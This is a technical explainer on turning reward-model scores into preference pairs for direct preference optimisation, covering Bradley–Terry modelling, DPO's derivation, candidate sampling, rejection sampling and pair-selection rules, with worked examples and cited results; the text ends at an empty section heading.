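# Constructing preference pairs from reward-model rankings for preference optimisation

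## Preference pairs, reward models and direct preference optimisation

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked as better ("chosen") and one as worse ("rejected"). Developers use such pairs late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate written demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Training on pairs moves the model towards the answers that people prefer. It suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which are hard to write down as a rule but which most people can judge by comparing two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

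The older way of using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without reinforcement learning or, in its original form, a separate reward model. However, developers now often use reward models to score and rank the responses from which they build the pairs.

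### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that stands for the quality of $y$ as an answer to $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links rewards to comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

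where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model is probabilistic because people disagree, with each other and sometimes with themselves. In the project behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

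The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any probability. A score of 2.4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded verdicts become as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. This amounts to minimising

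$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the collected pairs. The data may be richer than this formula requires. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain, labellers may report a win, a loss or a tie, or may mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one answer. The usual next step reduces all of this to a prompt, a chosen and a rejected response, and the strength of the preference drops out.

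As an invented example, suppose a language model has answered one prompt eight times and several reward models have scored each answer. The table gives each answer's average score and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary between reward models.

| Response | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 |
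| E | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| G | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| H | −2.6 | 0.4 |

The score gap between A and H is 2.4 − (−2.6) = 5.0. If the average scores are rewards in the Bradley–Terry sense, a labeller will prefer A to H with probability $\sigma(5.0)$, or about 99.3%. The gap between C and D is 0.2, which gives C only about a 55% chance of being preferred. This interpretation holds for reward models trained with the loss above. Some reward models learn from absolute ratings instead, and a gap of 1 on their scale need not correspond to a 73% chance of being preferred.

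### The objective and its solution

Seen as a probability distribution over responses, a language model is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model at the start of preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

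The KL divergence measures how far the new policy is from the reference policy, as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

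This problem has an exact solution. Write $g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference policy reweighted by reward. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(x,y)$$

over responses drawn from $\pi$. The function $g$ does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y g(x,y)$, makes it a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence from $\pi$ to that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

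$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose that the reference policy could produce only the eight responses in the table, each with probability 12.5%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A a probability of 41%, B 25% and H 0.3%. With $\beta = 10$, it stays close to the reference policy, giving A 15% and H 9%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99%, even though A's lead over B is only 0.5.

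A real language model can produce too many responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them. RLHF therefore approaches the solution step by step, by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy.

### Training a policy on pairs

DPO avoids $Z(x)$ by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

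The troublesome term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Putting the implicit reward in the place of $r_\phi$ in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

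$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\big].$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy being trained, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference policy. The expression inside $\sigma$ equals the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

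DPO thus fits a reward model of a special form, and the optimal policy for this reward model is the network being trained. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent here if their difference depends only on the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation is attractive in practice because it is simple. In *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code. The inputs are the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. The reference log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Training does not involve sampling new responses.

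The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate.

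This weight depends on the policy's own implicit rewards and not on the reward model's scores, so it does not measure how much better the chosen response is. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of exactly one half. For example, the table's pair A over H has a score gap of 5.0, and C over D has a gap of 0.2. Both pairs would enter the first update with the same weight and the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the loss takes into account which response won but not the size of the gap.

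With many verdicts on the same two responses, the size of the reward gap could be recovered from how often each response won. If C beat D in 55% of comparisons, the average loss would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.2, which is the gap in the table. A ranking puts C above D every time, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, with no finite minimum. The effect on a single pair is milder than the formula suggests, because training stops long before the loss reaches its limit and one set of parameters has to serve many thousands of prompts. Still, the loss has no term that keeps the gap near 0.2. Some variants of DPO restore the missing information. Offset DPO, which Lambert covers in the same lecture, requires the chosen response to win by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference.

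The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their absolute levels. Doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one changes the loss by the same amount as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth, because both changes quadruple the ratio. The chosen response can therefore become less likely during training while the loss improves. Lambert reports this in a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model.

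Frontier laboratories no longer use DPO as their main tool. Lambert calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model" and observes that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. Developers still use DPO to train open models such as SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, and NVIDIA combined it with a second loss on data scored by a reward model to train Nemotron 3. Most of the preference data for DPO now comes from strong models rather than from people.

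### From one ranking to many pairs

A ranking of $N$ responses contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Five responses give 10 pairs and the eight in the table give 28. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments with 200 responses per prompt, enough for 19,900 pairs.

One option is to use every pair in the ranking, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they fitted their reward model. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The pairs overlap heavily, however. In the table, A is the better response in seven pairs and H the worse response in seven. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all comparisons from a prompt together. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu,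 Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two losses, RRHF and PRO, that use a whole ranking at once.

Using every pair has another drawback for DPO, which is that the loss treats all labels as equally certain. In five of the 28 pairs in the table, the score gap is 0.5 or less, so the higher-scoring response would be preferred at most 62% of the time. The loss would treat these five labels as being as certain as the label on A and H. Developers therefore usually use only some of the pairs. A common choice is one pair per prompt, consisting of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

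How best to select pairs depends on what the ranking is for, and two uses are often confused. In the pipeline that Xiao and colleagues describe, the ranking supplies the label. If a developer picks A and B from the table, A goes into the dataset as chosen and B as rejected, and nobody compares the two. Labelling pairs this way takes almost no work beyond the scoring. But reward models make mistakes, and if one ranks A and B in the wrong order, the pair is mislabelled in the training data. The policy also cannot learn anything about human preference that the reward model has not captured.

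The ranking can instead decide only which pair a labeller sees. The developer sends A and B, unmarked, to a person or to another model that acts as judge, and the verdict determines which response counts as chosen. By the Bradley–Terry formula B should win about 38% of the time, and when it does, the pair enters the dataset against the order of the ranking. A misleading score then leads to a poor choice of question, but it does not by itself produce a false label. The verdict is also new information, which the developer can use to correct the reward model. (If the labeller is the same reward model that produced the ranking, the verdict merely repeats the ranking and the distinction disappears.)

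A over H is a safe label to take from the ranking, but asking a person to compare the two would mostly waste their time, since H is expected to win less than once in a hundred comparisons. The reward models' scores vary far more for A than for any other response, with a standard deviation of 1.5. This is a reason to hesitate before marking A as chosen if a developer takes labels straight from the scores. A developer who can pay for human judgements has a reason to ask people to compare A with other responses.

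## Generating and scoring the candidate responses

To get a ranking like the one in the example, a developer has to decide which model should generate the candidates, how much they should vary, how many to generate and how to score them. Most of these decisions trade quality against compute. The choice of model matters more, because training on responses from the wrong model can leave the policy worse than it was before training.

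### Which model writes the responses

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model in training or a recent copy of it, and off-policy if it comes from another model, a person or an old dataset. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, sorts common datasets by who wrote the responses. In some, one model wrote both responses in a pair. In others, two different models or people wrote them, and a reward model or a language model acting as judge usually supplied the label. Developers can also skip the judging and always mark the stronger model's response as chosen.

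Off-policy data take less work because one dataset can be used to train many models. Fully on-policy training needs a scorer throughout, because the responses change as the policy changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to generate one batch of responses from the model before training starts and mix it with existing off-policy data.

In *CroCo* (2026), on-policy responses worked better than responses from another model. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When it was trained on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The aya-3B responses were useful for training aya-3B itself, which improved in 11 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but EuroLLM-9B may have had little to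 learn from a model a third of its size.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared off-policy and on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is the share of comparisons a model wins against a GPT-4 model, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Before DPO, the model scored 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%, and three rounds of on-policy DPO, with new responses in each round, raised it to 45.4%. The on-policy run scored only 39.8% after its first round, so its lead came from the later rounds.

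A model's own responses can also become less useful for training as the model changes. In a summarisation test, Kim and colleagues generated pairs from a small model and trained on them for five passes. Performance levelled off early and fell after the first pass. A second run, which generated new pairs for each of five rounds, kept its advantage. This run also trained on five times as many distinct pairs, so the test does not separate the effect of newer pairs from the effect of more pairs. Kim and colleagues explain the result by arguing that each update moves the policy closer to the best policy, so the next batch contains more of the responses that the best policy would give, and the learner gets more information about the best policy from comparing such responses.

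This argument assumes that the model can already produce some good responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models of different strength in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. Their off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from ChatGPT and several open models. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both the on-policy and off-policy pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column shows how often, before training, PairRM preferred the model's own responses to those in UltraFeedback.

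| Model | Before training | After training on UltraFeedback responses | After training on own responses | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

On-policy responses gave Llama-3 three times the improvement that off-policy responses did, but made Phi-2 worse. Zephyr did best when it was trained on UltraFeedback responses first and then on its own. To find out why, Sun and colleagues built a third dataset from Llama-3's responses, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less diverse. Training the original Zephyr on this dataset raised its score only to 13.5%, about the same as training it on its own responses. When Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback,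 the same dataset raised its score from 20.8% to 29.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and benefits from high-quality responses later.

The measure in the table's last column can also help a developer choose between on-policy and off-policy data without any training. For each prompt, the developer compares each of two responses from the model with each of two off-policy responses, making four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half the time, on-policy data should work better. This test was correct for all four rows of the table, but it failed for a Zephyr model that had already been trained on its own responses in the first round. That model's responses won 58% of comparisons, yet training on UltraFeedback improved it more than training on its own responses again.

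The two responses in a pair can also come from two different policies, chosen so that comparing their responses is informative.

### Temperature and number of candidates

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. At a temperature of 1, it samples them at these rates. At 0.7, the likelier token's share rises to 88%, and near 0 the model almost always picks it. If the temperature is too low, the candidates are nearly identical and their ranking contains little information. Too high a temperature produces more poor candidates.

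Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, sample at a temperature of 0.7, and Kim and colleagues use 0.9 for summarisation. Some evidence suggests that 0.7 works well for the average response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their finished models at several temperatures, and nearly all the models' responses scored clearly higher rewards at 0.7 than at 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0.

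The number of candidates, $N$, varies widely. Kim and colleagues generate two per prompt, the minimum for a pair, and Liu and colleagues generate 64. Each candidate requires one generation and usually at least one call to the scorer. In a larger pool, the highest- and lowest-ranked responses are more extreme, which does not always help training.

### Three ways to score

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time. Scoring $N$ candidates takes $N$ calls, which can run in parallel, and gives a full ranking with score gaps. A pairwise model reads two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. This is closer to the comparisons used to train reward models, but the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of $N$.

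A tournament reduces that number. The developer pairs the candidates at random, uses the pairwise model to pick a winner from each pair, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. Every match eliminates one response, so $N$ candidates need $N-1$ matches. Each match also gives a labelled preference pair. If the eight responses from the example are paired in alphabetical order, the first round gives A over B, C over D, E over F and G over H. The second gives A over C and E over G, and the final gives A over E.

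| Scoring method | Calls | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | $N$ | 8 | 64 |
| Pairwise model, first round only | $N/2$ | 4 | 32 |
| Pairwise model, full tournament | $N-1$ | 7 | 63 |
| Pairwise model, every pair | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 | 2,016 |
| Language model rating each response | $N$ | 8 | 64 |

A tournament finds the best response but not the worst. H lost to G in the first round, but it may still be better than B, D or F, which also lost. A developer who wants to pair the best response with the worst can run a second knockout among the four first-round losers, which brings the total for eight candidates to ten comparisons.

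Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds improve policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used PaLM 2-L, a separate language model, to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. With eight candidates per prompt, pairs from the first round alone gave a win rate of 68.5%, and a full tournament gave 68.6%. With 64 candidates, the tournament raised the win rate from 68.8% to 71.1%. When the policies were scored with the reward model that had labelled the pairs, the gain was about two points in both cases, so part of the apparent benefit did not show up in PaLM 2-L's judgements.

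The third option is to use a general language model as the judge. This avoids training a reward model, and the developer can state the criteria in plain words. But a strong judge is expensive, and its verdict may depend on the order of the two responses. Liu and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from PaLM 2-L for every comparison in their evaluation, four of them with the order reversed. At that rate, a tournament among eight candidates would take 56 verdicts.

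A small judge may barely distinguish between responses. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, asked Mistral-7B to rate its own responses to about 60,000 prompts on a five-point scale. About 80% received a 4, which leaves most pairs tied. They instead drop the scorer and ask the model for a response that deserves 10 out of 10, then for one that deserves a lower score, and mark the first as chosen. They raise the lower target from 3 to 5 and then 9 over three rounds, so that the pairs become harder. This takes only two generations per pair, but nobody checks that the chosen response is better. Reward models and judges have biases of their own, such as a preference for longer responses.

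### Sampling from the policy that training aims for

DPO tries to find the best policy $\pi^*$ for a given reward. Liu and colleagues argue that the ideal pairs for this purpose would consist of responses from $\pi^*$ itself. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training has found it, but a developer who has a reward model can approximate it. Their method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), generates responses from the reference policy and discards some of them so that the rest follow the best policy for the reward model's scores. Compared with the reference policy, this target distribution makes each response more or less likely by a factor of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. The factor is largest for the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$. Rejection sampling accepts each response with a probability equal to its own factor divided by the largest one:

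$$P(\text{accept } y) = e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

The sum $Z(x)$ appears in both factors and cancels, so the developer needs only the scores. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues use, and A's score as $r_{\max}$, RSO would always accept A, and would accept B with a probability of 37%, C with 7% and H with 0.005%. RSO would accept every response if $\beta$ were very large, and only the top response, as best-of-N sampling does, if $\beta$ were near zero.

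In practice, the procedure for each prompt is as follows:

1. Generate 64 candidates from the reference policy.
2. Score each one by comparing it with a randomly chosen baseline response. The log-odds of beating the baseline serve as the reward.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with the probability above, using the highest score in the pool as $r_{\max}$.
4. Remove the accepted responses, recalculate $r_{\max}$ and repeat until there are eight.
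5. Pair the eight at random and let the reward model label the four pairs.

This takes 64 generations and 67 comparisons, 63 for the scores and four for the labels. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. Their samples do not follow the target distribution exactly, because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 already makes the candidates less varied than the reference policy's own distribution.

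On the summarisation task, RSO reached a win rate of 71.9% with four pairs per prompt, slightly higher than the 64-candidate tournament with 63 pairs. On a dialogue task, DPO on an existing set of human-labelled pairs reached 24.0%. Training on pairs sampled from the reference policy and labelled by the reward model reached 39.6%, and RSO, which adds the rejection step, reached 41.0%. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from using the model's own responses and the reward model's labels, and little from the rejection step. The rejection step made a larger difference in human evaluation, where raters choosing the best of three dialogue responses picked RSO's 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the version without rejection and 15% for DPO on the human-labelled pairs.

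### When almost every sample fails

RSO becomes inefficient when $\beta$ is small. Xiong and colleagues consider a reward gap of 1 between an average response and the best possible one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the value they use in all their experiments. The acceptance probability is then $e^{-1/0.1} = e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. A developer would need about 22,000 samples for each accepted response and 176,000 for eight.

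With only 64 candidates, the procedure still returns eight responses, because it recalculates $r_{\max}$ after every pass and always accepts the best remaining candidate. These are some of the better responses in the pool, but they approximate the target distribution poorly, because it consists mostly of responses so rare that 64 samples would seldom include one. Xiong and colleagues warn that training on such an approximation can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

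Multi-step RSO approaches the target through a series of distributions with progressively smaller $\beta$. In this example, its rule gives eleven steps. With equal intervals in $1/\beta$, the values of $\beta$ are 1.1, 0.55, 0.37 and so on down to 0.1. Each step covers only an eleventh of the distance, so the acceptance probability is $e^{-10/11}$, or about 40%. Eight accepted responses take about 20 samples per step, or about 220 in total.

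Filtering the same pool eleven times would save no sampling, because $0.40^{11}$ is again about 0.00005. Multi-step RSO saves sampling only when each step draws its candidates from a policy that already approximates the previous distribution. This requires training between steps, so the method replaces an impractical amount of sampling with several training runs.

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on a three-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The average reward was 2.15 for DPO, 2.25 for RSO and 2.59 for multi-step RSO. The best multi-step model came from the third round. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, multi-step RSO won 37 times and DPO 24 times, with 39 ties. Low acceptance under the small $\beta$ limited RSO's benefit, but RSO still did not fall below DPO.

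### Stopping when another candidate is unlikely to pay

RSO generates the same number of candidates for every prompt. If the first few responses to an easy question all score about the same, the next sixty will probably add little. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates candidates one at a time and checks after each whether to continue. It maximises the expected value of the best score minus a penalty of $c$ units of reward per candidate.

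Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1, and that $c = 0.1$. If the best score so far is 0.5 above the mean, one more candidate will raise it by 0.20 on average, so it is worth generating. If the best score is 1.5 above the mean, the expected gain is only 0.03 and sampling should stop. For a best score the same number of standard deviations above the mean, a smaller standard deviation also reduces the expected gain. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a best score half a standard deviation above the mean, the gain is 0.06, so sampling should stop in this case too.

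In reality the developer knows neither the mean nor the spread. BEACON starts with three candidates, estimates both from their scores and updates the estimates after each new one. It continues if

$$h\!\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right) > \frac{c}{\sigma},$$

where $z$ is the best score so far, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the current estimates of the mean and spread. The function $h$ gives the value of continuing, taking into account how uncertain the estimates are and how many candidates the budget still allows. The developer computes it once and stores it in a table. If the scores are normally distributed, this rule is optimal.

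On mathematics problems with a limit of 32 candidates, BEACON used an average of 15.8 for a small Llama model and 6.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with always generating 32, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 32.8% for the Llama model and from 55.2% to 54.0% for Qwen. BEACON adds waiting time because each decision depends on the previous score. Generating candidates in batches of four made the process 2.3 times as fast and raised the Llama model's average to 17.2 candidates.

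Wan and colleagues also used BEACON to build preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO for seven rounds on 7,500 mathematics problems. One version generated 16 candidates per problem and paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. The other let BEACON stop generating after three to 16 candidates and paired them the same way. The two versions were similarly accurate throughout, and BEACON needed fewer candidates as training went on and the model's responses became more consistent.

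However, the two versions used different scores. For BEACON alone, Wan and colleagues adjusted the reward according to whether the final answer was correct, for example doubling a positive score for a right answer and halving it for a wrong one. They used the adjusted rewards both to decide when to stop and to choose the pairs. BEACON's pairs therefore contained information about correctness that the fixed-size version lacked, which may have made up for some loss from the smaller pools. BEACON's stopping rule also counts only improvements to the best response as a benefit, although a preference pair needs a rejected response too.

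## Rules for picking pairs from a ranking

Once every candidate has a score, the developer needs a rule for turning the ranking into preference pairs. The table applies four rules to the eight responses from the earlier example, whose scores run from 2.4 for A to −2.6 for H. The last rule also considers how similar the responses are, so its result depends on more invented numbers, given below.

| Rule | Pairs | Chosen | Rejected |
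|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min pairing | 1 | A | H |
| Best against a random other | 1 | A | Any of B to H |
| Every pair with a score gap above 2.5 | 7 | A twice, B to F once each | H six times, G once |
| Largest score gap relative to distance | 1 | A | G |

### The best response against the worst

Max–min pairing marks the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. In the example, this gives A over H, with a score gap of 5.0, and leaves the other six responses out of the dataset. The main argument for the rule is that reward-model errors are least likely to reverse the order of the two responses whose scores are furthest apart.

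Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this argument in *West-of-N*. Suppose a model's estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$. In a very large pool, the pair that the rule picks has an estimated probability at least as high as that of any other pair, including the pair with the clearest true preference. The estimate is at most $\epsilon$ too low for the clearest pair and at most $\epsilon$ too high for the picked pair, so if everyone would agree about the clearest pair, the label on the picked pair is correct with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, that probability is at least 90%. The condition is demanding because the error limit has to hold for every pair, and max–min pairing selects extreme responses that may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

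Pace and colleagues used best-and-worst pairs to train reward models, not policies. They trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset, sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the other half, and ran a tournament to find the best and worst. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. With only two responses per prompt, the new pairs made the reward model worse, because the preference model had to label every pair, however close. Discarding the pairs with the least confident labels improved the reward model further.

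Other developers were using the same rule to train policies at about that time. Pace and colleagues mention self-rewarding language models, which score their own responses, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that works without a reference policy. The SimPO recipe samples five responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest. *DCRM* adopts this recipe as its baseline. Max–min pairing is still used in 2026, usually with filters that remove some of the pairs.

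### The best response against a random other

A developer can also keep the best response as chosen and draw the rejected one uniformly at random from the rest. In the example, this pairs A with any of the other seven responses, and the average score gap falls from 5.0 to 2.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would disagree with the label about 15% of the time, compared with 0.7% for A over H. The benefit is that the policy trains on rejected responses that include ordinary ones as well as obvious failures.

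GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. To build a widely used version of the dataset, the Zephyr developers took the highest-rated response as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected.

### Every pair above a threshold

Both of these rules discard most of the ranking. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, keep every pair with a large enough score gap. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

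1. Sample 16 responses from the model and score each with a reward model.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, divide the score gap by a temperature $\tau$ and apply the logistic function $\sigma$.
3. Keep the pair if the result exceeds a threshold $\eta$, with the higher-scoring response as chosen.

With $\tau = 1$, step 2 gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response wins. Khaki and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which correspond to score gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. A score gap of 2.5 corresponds to a threshold of 0.92.

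In the example, seven pairs have a gap above 2.5. One is A over G, and the other six are A through F over H, so a single bad response supplies most of the data for this prompt. If H is, for instance, an answer in the wrong language, those six pairs mainly teach the policy to avoid the wrong language. The rule also marks F as a chosen response, although F scores below the pool's average of 0.5.

Lowering the threshold reduces H's influence but does not remove it. A minimum gap of 1.39 keeps 15 pairs, and H is the rejected response in seven of them. A developer could instead limit how many pairs each response may enter, or choose the rejected response by its distance from the pool's average, as Xiao and colleagues do.

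The same imbalance arises between prompts. A prompt with widely spread scores can contribute dozens of pairs, while one with similar scores contributes none. In one RS-DPO experiment, a threshold of 0.90 kept 3,449 pairs from 12,193 prompts, so at least 72% of the prompts dropped out. With a second reward model, trained on more data, the same threshold kept 12,611 pairs from the same prompts, because this model's scores were more spread out. A threshold that suits one reward model may be much too strict for another.

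Khaki and colleagues compared the rules on Llama-2-7B with 10,300 prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. The win rate is the share of 300 AlpacaEval questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, with no correction for length.

| Training data | Pairs | MT-Bench | Win rate |
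|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| Best against a random other | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Max–min pairing | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

All three rules gave higher win rates than the human-labelled pairs, which fits the earlier evidence for training a model on its own responses. The differences between the rules are harder to interpret because each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Khaki and colleagues also ran RS-DPO with a threshold of 0.85 and a temperature of 0.8. These settings require the same gap as the last row of the table, 1.39, and produced an almost identical dataset of 63,796 pairs, but the win rate was 77.3% instead of 79.7%.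 A difference of one or two points, like the one between max–min pairing and RS-DPO at 0.90, could therefore easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, on prompts from the WebGPT question-answering dataset, the random rule had a slightly higher win rate than max–min pairing (69.9% against 69.2%) but again a lower MT-Bench score (5.04 against 5.24). Lowering the RS-DPO threshold did not always help on these prompts. With the better reward model, going from 0.85 to 0.80 doubled the number of pairs to 70,510 but cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Khaki and colleagues suggest that the responses within the added pairs were too similar in quality. Dataset size does not seem to explain RS-DPO's lead on MT-Bench, since the lead remained when they reduced the number of pairs to match the number of prompts.

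### The score gap relative to distance

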